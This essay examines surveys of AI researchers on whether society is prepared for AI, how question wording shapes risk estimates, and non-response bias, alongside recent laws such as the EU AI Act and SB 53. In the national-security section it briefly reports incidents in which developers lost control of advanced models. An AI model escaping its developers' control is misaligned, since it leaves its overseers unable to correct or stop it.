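Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can reverse, watching closely for mistakes and keeping alternatives available, rather than relying on better forecasts. A hospital that still employs people who can read scans without AI, for example, can switch the AI off if it turns out to be unreliable. On this view, a society can be fairly well prepared without knowing what is coming. The drawback is that the hospital pays for skills it may never need.

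### What a researcher who disagrees is claiming

No society can fully prepare for AI, because some effects will surprise everyone and guarding against all the others would leave little money for anything else. If "not prepared" meant only "not fully prepared", three in four researchers would have agreed to a trivial claim, because no society is fully prepared for any technology.

Some respondents may have meant just that, but most probably didn't, since skeptical researchers disagreed much more strongly than supportive ones. More plausibly, researchers thought society was falling short of what it could reasonably do, either because it had not taken known precautions or because it would be too slow to notice and correct mistakes. Many probably had laws in mind, since the statement came in the section on regulation.

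Events can support or contradict this version of the claim. Two cases from 2026 give some idea of how institutions are doing.

### A conference changes its rules

STOC is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its program committee, a panel of researchers, selects the best of the papers submitted each year. The committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, it limited each author to five submissions, made all submissions public under the authors' names, and required a video of an author explaining the work. It allowed authors and reviewers to use AI.

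In November 2026, the public list *STOC 2027 Submissions* contained 1,665 submissions, slightly more than twice as many as either of the two previous conferences, which had each drawn about 800.

The committee adapted quickly and with some foresight. It was reacting to tools that researchers already used, but it had new rules in place before the extra papers arrived. The number of papers still doubled. It might have risen further without the rules, but a limit of five per author does little when many more people each submit one or two. The videos address the committee's real worry, whether authors understand their own papers, and could help however many papers arrive.

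The committee also adopted the rules as an experiment, so it can drop whatever fails before the next conference. This fits Collingridge's preference for decisions that can be reversed. But few institutions can change their rules so easily. A conference starts afresh every year, and a few dozen specialists can decide how to run it, whereas changing employment law or school exams requires agreement among people who want different things.

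### Laws passed since the survey

The European Union's AI Act was already under discussion when the Wisconsin researchers answered their questionnaire. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. The proposal identified high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and set duties for the companies involved, including human oversight. Some of the dangers were already known, but the Commission showed foresight by acting before most employers had bought such systems.

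The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which can write, code and answer questions on almost anything. Lawmakers added some during the negotiations. According to the EA Crux Project's *Meta & Structural Indicators*, an online reference work, those rules began to apply in August 2025, 29 months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The rules came late, though not especially slowly for a law covering 27 countries.

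The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on July 27, less than a week before the deadline, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The part of the Act that showed the most foresight therefore doesn't bind anyone yet, so the EU still hasn't adapted to the harms it foresaw.

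The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. The ban began to apply in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). This was late, since DeepNude, a widely reported app of this kind, had appeared in 2019.

In the United States, California and New York have passed laws aimed mainly at very large harms from the most capable systems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. It requires big developers to publish their safety plans, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives them only 72 hours to report. It covers developers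 with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers.

These two laws show more foresight than the European ban, because legislators acted before a disaster of that size had happened. They also fit Collingridge's advice, since early reports of incidents help people notice mistakes. But they mostly provide information. In the cycle that Bernardi and colleagues describe, they help society identify risks but do little to carry out a response. A state that receives a report within 72 hours still needs people who understand it and have the power and money to act. The laws also leave out most of the effects that the Wisconsin researchers were asked about, such as inequality and job losses from automation.

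### Later surveys of experts

The researchers answered before any of these laws were in force, so we can't tell from their answers whether society has since caught up or fallen further behind. To find out, someone would have to ask AI researchers about the same statement again, and no published survey seems to have done this. The closest surveys since then were of other experts and covered a slightly different topic.

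The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed about 350 foreign policy experts for *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power by 2035* (2026). The experts predicted, on a scale from 0 to 100, how coherent AI governance would be in 2035. The mean was 32, and more than 80% scored it below 50. In a companion article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* (2026), the Council reported that only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI, and concluded that no one was prepared to govern the capabilities that could be coming.

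The 5% figure supports the idea that experts still see institutions as too slow. The slider is weaker evidence because coherence is not the same as preparedness. Governments could have very different rules that each work well at home, or share a treaty that doesn't work. More than 70% of the experts thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, which suggests they expect institutions to adapt late.

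Another survey was about people more than institutions. Anderson and Rainie (2026), in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, reported the views of 386 technology experts on how resilient people would be once AI played a much larger role in their lives. Some 45% answered "a little" or "not at all", while about half thought people would be somewhat to very resilient. These answers were far more divided than those from 2022. But the sample was not random, and fewer than one in ten of the invited experts took part. Many also wrote that individual toughness would not be enough and that institutions had to change first, so some may have had faith in people but little in governments.

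National security specialists were also pessimistic. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed 111 of them for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) and reported "policy unreadiness" as one of the main concerns. One respondent, quoted in the institute's announcement, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, complained of having almost no legal frameworks or guidelines for using AI. The survey closed before several incidents in which developers lost control of advanced models, and the report's lead author thought these incidents would have changed the answers.

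The best-worded question on preparedness comes from *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed about 500 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in 2022 and a similar number in 2023. The officials rated how far they agreed that they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their job at that moment. Across the two years, 52% felt inadequately informed and 30% felt adequately informed.

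In this survey, it is clear who is supposed to be prepared, for what task and when. The officials were also describing their own position, which they knew better than anyone. People can misjudge their own knowledge, and feeling informed is only a small part of being prepared. But an official could act on this answer by asking for training or expert advice, and another survey could show whether it had helped. Most of the officials had little reason to hurry, since 57% thought they were unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years.

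## Which harms researchers name, and how the question shapes the answer

The Wisconsin team asked researchers whether AI would have unintended consequences but did not ask them to name any. Two larger surveys have since asked researchers which harms concern them. Misinformation came at or near the top in both, but the surveys seem to disagree about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. In one survey, 3% of researchers named it as their greatest worry, while in the other, half gave such an outcome at least a 5% chance.

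### The UCL survey

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed AI researchers around the world from June 20 to July 22, 2024. Like Bao, they found people through their publications, but they used arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journals review them, because it is popular with researchers outside universities. They collected 43,325 papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language technology, and emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors out of 165,226. The final sample was 4,260 people. Among those who gave a country, a quarter worked in the United States.

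One question in the UCL survey listed ways AI could harm people's lives and let respondents tick several. The spread of false information was the most common choice, at 77%, followed by the use of data without consent (65%) and cybercrime (59%). The British public had picked the same top three from the same list a year earlier. Among researchers, reduced social interaction came fourth.

The question was only whether AI "could" have each effect, so researchers could tick a harm without much conviction. Ticking one isn't a sign of pessimism either, since the same researchers ticked many benefits, including better access to education (75%) and easier jobs (72%), according to the news site Tech Brew (2025). While 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, only 9% thought the reverse. Even so, the researchers considered it more important for society to debate the risks than the benefits, according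 to the survey's first report, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

The team also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. To count the answers, the team sorted them into categories, which social scientists call coding. Software for grouping texts by topic didn't help, so people did the coding by hand. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drafted 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and assigned up to three to each answer.

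Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes doing most of this coding and acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories. The team does not report testing whether a second person, working alone, would have sorted the answers the same way. The choice of categories matters far more than chance, which would move a figure of 10% by only about one percentage point with nearly 4,000 answers.

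The most common worry, malicious use, made up only 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%), the effect on jobs (7.1%) and the public's poor understanding of AI (5.4%). Existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4%, or roughly 126 people. A few answers resembled the Wisconsin statements. One person wrote only "Unexpected negative outcomes", and another wrote that "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.

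The share of researchers who name misinformation as a concern depends heavily on the question format. When it was on a list, 77% selected it, but when they had to choose one worry and describe it in their own words, fewer than 9% mentioned it. Those who named a different worry may still be concerned about misinformation.

### How many of these worries are unintended consequences?

The Wisconsin statement was about unintended effects, whereas many of the worries in the UCL survey are about deliberate harm. The table sorts some of the larger categories.

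| Worry | Share of answers | Does anyone intend the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Yes, the user does |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Unclear, since the answers cover both carelessness and ill will |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | Often, though chatbots also produce errors that nobody wanted |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | Employers intend their own job cuts, but not mass unemployment |
| Bias | 4.5% | Rarely |
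| Errors and other limits of performance | 4.0% | No |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | No |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% | Partly, since companies seek market power |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Usually not |
| Loss of skills | 2.3% | No |

The most common worry is therefore a consequence that the user intends but the developer does not. Misuse is harder to classify. The UCL team defined it as "incorrect or inappropriate use", which sounds accidental, but its sample answer warns of a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds deliberate. Karanam found that few respondents described a specific case, leaving it unclear who would do the harm and whether they would mean to, so their answers can't be reliably sorted into intended and unintended harms.

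Some common answers are about how people think about AI or how governments regulate it, rather than the effects of AI systems. Besides those who worried about the public's poor understanding, 5.1% worried about hype and 4.0% about regulation, whether too much, too little or badly designed.

Existential risk is at the other extreme. The UCL team's example is "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction", which presumably no developer would want, so it would be an unintended consequence. Yet few researchers put existential risk first.

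These differences matter for acting on the surveys because testing a system before release can catch bias and errors, but does much less to stop criminals from using a system that works well. A government that read the 90.3% figure and prepared only for accidents would miss the worry researchers mention most.

### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times, most recently in 2024. In October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, still described the 2024 results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics. The fullest published results are from October 2023 and appear in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2025 paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

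The team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It offered them $50 and described the survey as being about the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk. 2,778 people took part. Each saw a random selection of the questions, so that the team could cover many topics and compare different wordings.

A group of 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Manipulation of public opinion followed at 79%. Then came dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian rulers using it to control their people (73%) and worse economic inequality (71%). Fewer than half (47%) were this concerned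 that near-full automation would leave most people economically powerless.

Most of these scenarios involve people who intend harm, as do many of the UCL answers. A rating of "extreme concern" doesn't show whether the respondent thought the scenario likely, disastrous or both. The team asked researchers to estimate the probability of the worst outcomes.

Nearly everyone received a question about "high-level machine intelligence", machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines would one day exist, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person then received one of three questions that were more directly about extinction. The table gives the median (middle) answer to each question.

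| Outcome | Number of answers | Median probability | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence turns out extremely badly | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

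*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, cites a mean of 16.2% for the version about AI advances with no time limit. That is more than three times the median, which shows that a minority of researchers gave very high numbers.

About 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. The Wisconsin survey similarly found a large ambivalent group.

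In the table, the median probability given for human extinction from losing control of AI is twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. This is logically inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. A likely reason is that naming a specific cause makes an event easier to picture, which makes it seem more probable.

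The doubling of the median overstates the difference in answers. Many people choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of respondents give 10% or more. The shares giving at least 10% were 47% and 51%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the medians were also 5% and 10% in the 2022 wave, so the wording probably has some effect.

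### How 3% and one half can both be true

A researcher can honestly name different harms in two surveys without changing her mind. She might think there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually lead to human extinction, and also be almost certain that people will use AI to flood the next election with fake videos, having already seen some. If AI Impacts asks her for the probability of extinction, she answers 5%, as high as or higher than the answers of half the respondents. If the UCL team asks what one thing worries her most, she writes "fake news", and the coder files her answer under misinformation.

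The UCL question asked people to choose their main worry, while AI Impacts asked them to estimate the chance of one particular danger, extinction. Out of 100 researchers, 50 could give extinction at least a 5% chance while just three of those 50 name it as their main worry, because the other 47 worry more about something else.

The two surveys reached different people in different years, which could explain some of the gap. But the AI Impacts survey has the same pattern on its own. Its respondents gave substantial probabilities to extinction, yet when they judged the eleven scenarios, false information came first and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI whose goals were "not set right" came seventh.

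Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook that Bao used, has argued that a highly advanced AI could follow its instructions to the letter and still produce a result nobody wanted. When the AI Impacts survey asked about this problem, 54% of respondents called it very important or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

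The imaginary researcher's answers are still odd, because a 5% chance of losing eight billion people averages out to 400 million deaths, far more than anyone expects from fake videos. If she meant the 5% literally and worried in proportion to the expected harm, she should have named extinction in both answers.

Perhaps people don't worry in that way. They may care more about harms that are close, familiar or within their power to prevent, and only one of the extinction questions set a time limit, so the others could cover extinction far in the future. Or perhaps she meant 5% only as a way of saying that she couldn't rule extinction out. Grace and her critics disagree mainly about this second possibility.

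### The dispute over probability questions

O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for the probability of extinction reveals very little about how diverse or uncertain researchers' opinions are, and excludes other ways of thinking about risk.

This criticism fits the headlines, which reduced the survey to a single number, better than it fits the survey itself. Answers varied enormously, as the paper emphasizes, and the survey's eleven scenarios gave respondents other risks to consider, such as bias and inequality. But the list did influence their answers. Only 115 people added a scenario of their own, and the eleven did not include hype or public misunderstanding, which both came up often in the UCL survey.

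Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected further objections from invited researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some questions told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully.

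The assumption matters because researchers' views on AGI are related to the harms they name. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%) and much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). A researcher who doubts that such machines are possible can still answer a question that assumes them, but the answer is weak evidence of what that person expects to happen. However, the three direct questions about extinction made no such explicit assumption, and respondents gave probabilities at least as high, so the assumption is unlikely to explain the headline result.

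Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it did not specify how AI would cause extinction, and that such vague talk draws attention away from more urgent problems. The wording about loss of control partly addresses the first complaint, though it still leaves out most of how extinction would happen. Grace replied that it was worth knowing whether most researchers consider existential risk a real concern, and that such a survey need not replace work on other problems.

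Critics also pointed to the survey's funders, some of which support the effective altruism movement, where many people think AI could cause extinction. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone. She also points out that half of the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation before seeing any mention of extinction, even as an example.

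It is unclear whether people can estimate the risk of AI causing extinction at all. Grace and colleagues describe a study in which college graduates estimated this risk. Some first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance that lightning will kill someone. Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of participants who had seen no examples.

Grace replies that a researcher who believes the chance is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number should choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all those answers also meant tiny probabilities. People who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than those who had not. She also notes that the lightning result is, as far as she knows, the only one of its kind, and that estimates people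 make after seeing such examples may be no more accurate.

These replies make it unlikely that the typical respondent really meant one in a million, but they don't show that 5% is a considered estimate. The median was also 5% among researchers who had thought little or very little about the social effects of such machines. Grace rightly uses this to show that activists did not produce the result. It also supports Dietterich, because some of these researchers couldn't remember ever having thought about the subject before they gave a number.

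The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It stayed the same between the last two surveys even though respondents came to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner, moving the date by which they gave it an even chance of being possible from 2060 to 2047. They may have had good reasons not to change their view of the danger, or 5% may be a number people readily choose for something that seems unlikely but possible. The answer isn't automatic, though, since the median was 2% when other researchers surveyed a similar group in 2019.

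The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about every occupation, they gave 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Even on the task question alone, respondents who were asked when a given probability would be reached put an even chance 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for the probability by a given year implied 34 years.

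Grace concedes much of this. She calls experts' predictions inconsistent and unreliable, and she does not recommend acting on the exact numbers. She also says it is unclear what respondents had in mind, since the direct questions combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Someone who gave 5% might have pictured a world where everyone is alive but machines make all the important decisions. Headlines about AI "wiping out" humanity therefore reflected only part of what the question covered.

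She thinks the question is still worth asking because people used to claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey proved them wrong. She adds that governments already rely on guesses about the future when they decide whether to speed up a technology or regulate it, so they may as well hear the guesses of people who know the subject. The first argument is stronger because it holds even if the numbers are inaccurate, as long as many researchers gave a probability above zero.

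### What the open question leaves out

The UCL question avoids these difficulties because respondents didn't have to forecast anything or accept an assumption about future machines. But it has other problems, which affect the 3% figure.

The team asked respondents to name one thing, so those who did left out any second or third worry. Someone who fears extinction but worries slightly more about war is counted the same as someone who worries about war and dismisses extinction. But some respondents did not follow the instruction. The published shares add up to about 137%, so the team must have given many answers more than one code. If those answers had two codes each, they made up 37% of the total, and if they had three, about 18%. People who wrote a long answer could therefore have several worries counted, while those who followed the instruction had only one.

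The boundaries between categories matter even more. Besides existential risk (3.4%), the team had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and the disempowerment of humans (1.0%). If no answer had more than one of these codes, the five categories would total 12.0% of answers, more than malicious use. Any overlap would lower that total. Karanam accepts that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

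It would be wrong simply to replace 3% with 12%, because some answers in these categories have little to do with extinction, such as one about making high-stakes decisions with AI that might not share people's interests. Merging categories this broadly would also raise the figures for other worries. The UCL team calculated that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Misinformation would reach as much as 13% if it included manipulation, fraud, low-quality AI content and the difficulty of telling machines from people. However the answers are grouped, more researchers put the way people use AI first than put losing control of it first.

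The word "worries" is also vague. It might refer to the most likely harm, the worst one, or the one the respondent had read about most recently. AI Impacts' question about how much "concern" its scenarios deserved has the same ambiguity.

The UCL result is good evidence that existential risk was the top worry of only a small minority of researchers in mid-2024, but it is weak evidence of how many took the risk seriously. O'Donovan and colleagues call the figure a "corrective" to the focus on long-term, speculative risks, which is reasonable as a description of researchers' priorities. It doesn't correct the AI Impacts result, because a researcher can rank existential risk low and still give it a 5% probability. Asking the same people both questions, and having them explain any mismatch, would resolve more than repeating either survey.

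### A catastrophe as bad as nuclear war

A third way to ask about extreme risks is to ask whether people agree with a statement. Julian Michael and colleagues did this in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of people who had published at conferences on natural language processing, the branch of AI behind chatbots. According to Grace and colleagues, 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part. Respondents judged whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". About 36% agreed and 64% disagreed.

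The words "plausible" and "could" make the statement easy to agree with, and a person who put the chance at 2% might well do so. But nuclear war is an extreme standard for harm. In their comments, some respondents objected to the comparison and said they would have agreed with a less extreme version. The 36% figure therefore probably understates how many respondents were seriously concerned about the harm AI could do.

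The phrase "decisions made by AI" narrows the statement further. A terrorist who used a chatbot to design a virus would have made the decision himself, so a respondent who feared that could still disagree with the statement. Malicious use was the leading worry in the UCL survey, so this wording may have excluded much of what researchers fear most.

The difference between the 36% from 2022 and the half who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance in 2023 is more likely to come from the questions and from who received them than from growing concern. Concern could have grown, since OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, but half of the respondents to AI Impacts' own 2022 survey had also given extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

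### Newer evidence on extreme risks

All three surveys are old for such a fast-moving field. Tech Brew pointed out that even the UCL team asked its questions before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

Concern seems to have grown since then. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement warning of "a real risk" that AI's abilities will outrun people's capacity to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Because signing was voluntary, the statement doesn't show what share of their colleagues agree.

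Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 what rate of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. Researchers have probably become more cautious, but some of the difference may again be due to wording. A researcher can favor a slowdown as a precaution without thinking it the most hopeful course. The new result also concerns only frontier AI, while the 2023 question covered AI as a whole.

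## Who answered, and what their answers are evidence of

Each of the three teams drew up its own list of AI researchers, and most people on each list did not respond to the invitation. The answers may differ from the views of the field. Even if they don't, it is unclear how much AI researchers know about society.

### Who was on the lists

| | Wisconsin survey | AI Impacts survey | UCL survey |
|---|---|---|---|
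| Date | March–April 2022 | October 2023 | June–July 2024 |
| Source of names | Articles in Web of Science, 2010–2020 | Papers from 2022 at five AI conferences and in one journal | Papers on arXiv, January 2020 to February 2024 |
| Who received invitations | Corresponding authors in the US | Authors in any country | Randomly chosen authors in any country |
| People invited | 29,655 | 18,459 | 99,516 |
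| Payment | None | $50 | None |
| Published response rate | 8% | 15% | 7.6% |
| Respondents analyzed | 2,199 (7.4% of those invited) | 2,778 (15%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

The Wisconsin list included many people who apply AI in other fields. A biologist in Ohio who used machine learning to sort images of cells in 2012 could be on it, but would almost certainly not be on the AI Impacts list, which included only people who had published at leading AI venues. A student in Paris who was the fourth author of a conference paper could be on the AI Impacts and UCL lists, but not on Wisconsin's.

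The best list of people to survey depends on the question. Authors at leading conferences probably know most about where the methods are going, while people who use AI in medicine or engineering see more of how it works with real patients and machines. A result that holds across several lists deserves more trust than one from a single list. AI Impacts has some evidence of such agreement. Its 2022 survey covered two conferences, and its 2023 survey added three more and a journal. Grace and colleagues found that authors from the old and new venues had similar opinions.

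All three surveys had few respondents from industry. Scientists and engineers in companies made up 16.5% of the Wisconsin respondents. In the UCL survey, 77% of respondents worked for universities or research organizations, and the remaining 23% included people in government as well as industry. People in industry were much less likely than people in universities to answer the AI Impacts survey.

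Newer surveys of other experts have the same gap. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) covers researchers in AI safety and ethics, and lists as a limitation that it included too few from industry "relative to their influence". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 specialists in AI risk, nine of whom worked for a company that builds frontier AI. A handful of such companies make the most capable systems, so most of the answers in these surveys come from people outside the companies doing that work.

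The Wisconsin survey covered only the United States by design. In the UCL survey, three-quarters of those who named a country worked outside the United States, across 91 countries. But the questionnaire was only in English, and China, which produces a very large share of the world's AI research, accounted for just 8%. Answers can vary by region. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had taken their first degree in Asia gave a median probability of 10% to human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America. Nobody knows whether researchers in China or India would have judged their own societies as unprepared as the Americans judged theirs.

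### How many people answered

The UCL and Wisconsin teams calculated their response rates differently, so the rates of 7.6% and 8% are not directly comparable, although O'Donovan and colleagues describe them as in line. The UCL rate includes all 7,595 questionnaires that people started, while Wisconsin counted only people who completed at least four-fifths of theirs. UCL respondents completed 5,318 questionnaires, and the team analyzed only the 4,260 of these with a "yes" on the consent form, or about 4.3% of the people it had invited.

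Dead email addresses may explain part of the difference. The Wisconsin team calculated its response rate after removing the 17% of its emails that bounced, while the UCL rate counts everyone on the mailing list. If the same share of UCL's emails bounced, its 4,260 respondents would be about 5.2% of the people who received an email.

Such rates are common in this field. The survey for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) went out in May 2024 to authors from leading machine learning conferences, who were told only that it concerned AI. Of those invited, 6.2% answered at least one question. AI Impacts got a higher response rate, probably in large part because it paid respondents. It first tried the survey on two small groups, offering $50 to only one of them. That group responded so much more often that the team offered the money to everyone. Payment also helps by attracting people with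 no special interest in the subject.

### How much the missing answers could matter

Sampling error is the difference that chance can make when a team surveys a random sample instead of everyone. For the finding that 75.9% of the Wisconsin respondents did not think society was prepared, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.759 × 0.241 ÷ 2,199) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. For the 90.3% who expected unintended consequences, it is 1.2 points. These margins would be right if the team had picked the 2,199 people at random and all of them had answered. In fact they chose themselves, and the error from that could be much larger.

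Suppose that x is the percentage of non-respondents who would have called society unprepared. With 8% of people responding, the figure for everyone invited is

0.08 × 75.9 + 0.92 × x

This falls below 50% only if x is less than about 48%, so the non-respondents would have to differ from the respondents by 28 points, which is a lot. But even 2,199 answers give little protection against non-response bias. If the non-respondents differed by only 10 points, the survey's figure would be off by about 9 points, five times the sampling error. If we knew nothing about the non-respondents, the figure for everyone could be anywhere from 6% to 98%.

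Whether a gap of 28 points is plausible depends on how much more likely worried researchers would have to be to answer. If opinion on the list were evenly split, about 12% of the worried researchers and about 4% of the rest would have had to answer to produce a sample that was 75.9% worried. Worried researchers would then have been about three times as likely to take part. If they were twice as likely, the true share of worried researchers on the list would be about 61%, and if they were one and a half times as likely, about 68%.

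Some imbalance of this kind is likely. The questionnaire took fifteen minutes and was unpaid, and people who think AI is bad for society have more reason to complete it. News about the use of AI in Russia's war on Ukraine, which Bao mentions as a possible influence on the response rate, may have added to the imbalance. But a threefold difference in response rates seems too large for an academic survey that asked about benefits as well as risks. Most of the researchers on the list probably did think society was unprepared, though the true share could be, say, 65% rather than 75.9%. The finding on unintended consequences is more secure, because an evenly divided list could have produced it only if people who expected such consequences were more than nine times as likely to answer as those who didn't.

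### What the teams checked

Bao looked for non-response bias by comparing people who answered the first email with those who answered only after one, two or three reminders, on the assumption that people who need three reminders are probably more like those who never answer. The four groups did not differ significantly in age, gender or job title. Their fields differed a little, with more engineers and fewer social scientists answering after the last reminder than after the first email. Bao concluded that the sample had no "overt self-selection biases".

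That conclusion is too strong, because the comparison covered only people's backgrounds, which are a poor guide to their views on AI. In Bao's analysis, age and gender together explained less than one percent of the differences in how much risk researchers saw in AI. A sample could therefore match the whole list in age and gender and still contain far too many pessimists. The same problem affects Bao's comparison with US computer scientists in general, whose gender and ethnic mix was within about six percentage points of the sample's.

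One check found that early and late respondents paid similar attention to political and science news. This is useful because researchers who followed political news closely tended to see more risk in AI. If worried people had rushed to answer the first email, we might expect the early group to have followed the news more closely than the late group. The obvious next step would be to compare the two groups' answers on preparedness, which the team could do with data it already has.

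AI Impacts used public sources to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list. Grace and colleagues then checked whether these groups gave different answers. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of both respondents and non-respondents. Among highly cited authors, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents, so having too few highly cited authors probably did not distort that result.

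This check can't show whether worried people answered more often than unworried people with the same job, gender and number of citations. The team tried to prevent that by describing the topic vaguely, but its emails linked to earlier surveys, which were already well known. Only about 10% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If such people were overrepresented, they would have pushed the results up, because respondents who had thought more gave extinction a higher median probability (9%, against 5% for those who had thought less).

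The direct way to learn what non-respondents think is to ask them again. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes how Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried this after a survey in 2012 and 2013 on when machines would match human abilities. They were concerned that skeptics had refused to take part. One conference speaker had written, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They picked 28 non-respondents at random and sent them personal emails urging them to respond and explaining that an answer would help measure bias. Three replied, and all three expected such machines sooner than the average respondent in their group. This didn't support the concern, but three people can't represent the rest. A similar follow-up with more effort or money behind it would tell us more about the Wisconsin results than a comparison of ages.

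### What AI researchers know about

Judging the two Wisconsin statements takes knowledge of both how AI systems work and how institutions respond to them, but in different proportions. Researchers have experience with software, so their expectation of unintended consequences deserves considerable weight. Whether society is prepared depends on schools, courts, employers and regulators, which few AI researchers study. A computer scientist may know exactly why a chatbot states falsehoods with confidence, but that is of little help in predicting how a court will treat a libel claim against the company that runs it.

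Grace and colleagues similarly note that their respondents are experts in AI research rather than in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect AI's course. They also cite a 2022 exercise in which forecasters with strong records gave a median probability of 0.38% to AI causing human extinction by 2100, while AI specialists gave 3%. The two kinds of expertise evidently led to very different numbers, but this doesn't show that the specialists were wrong, since nobody can check such a forecast and the forecasters may have known too little about AI.

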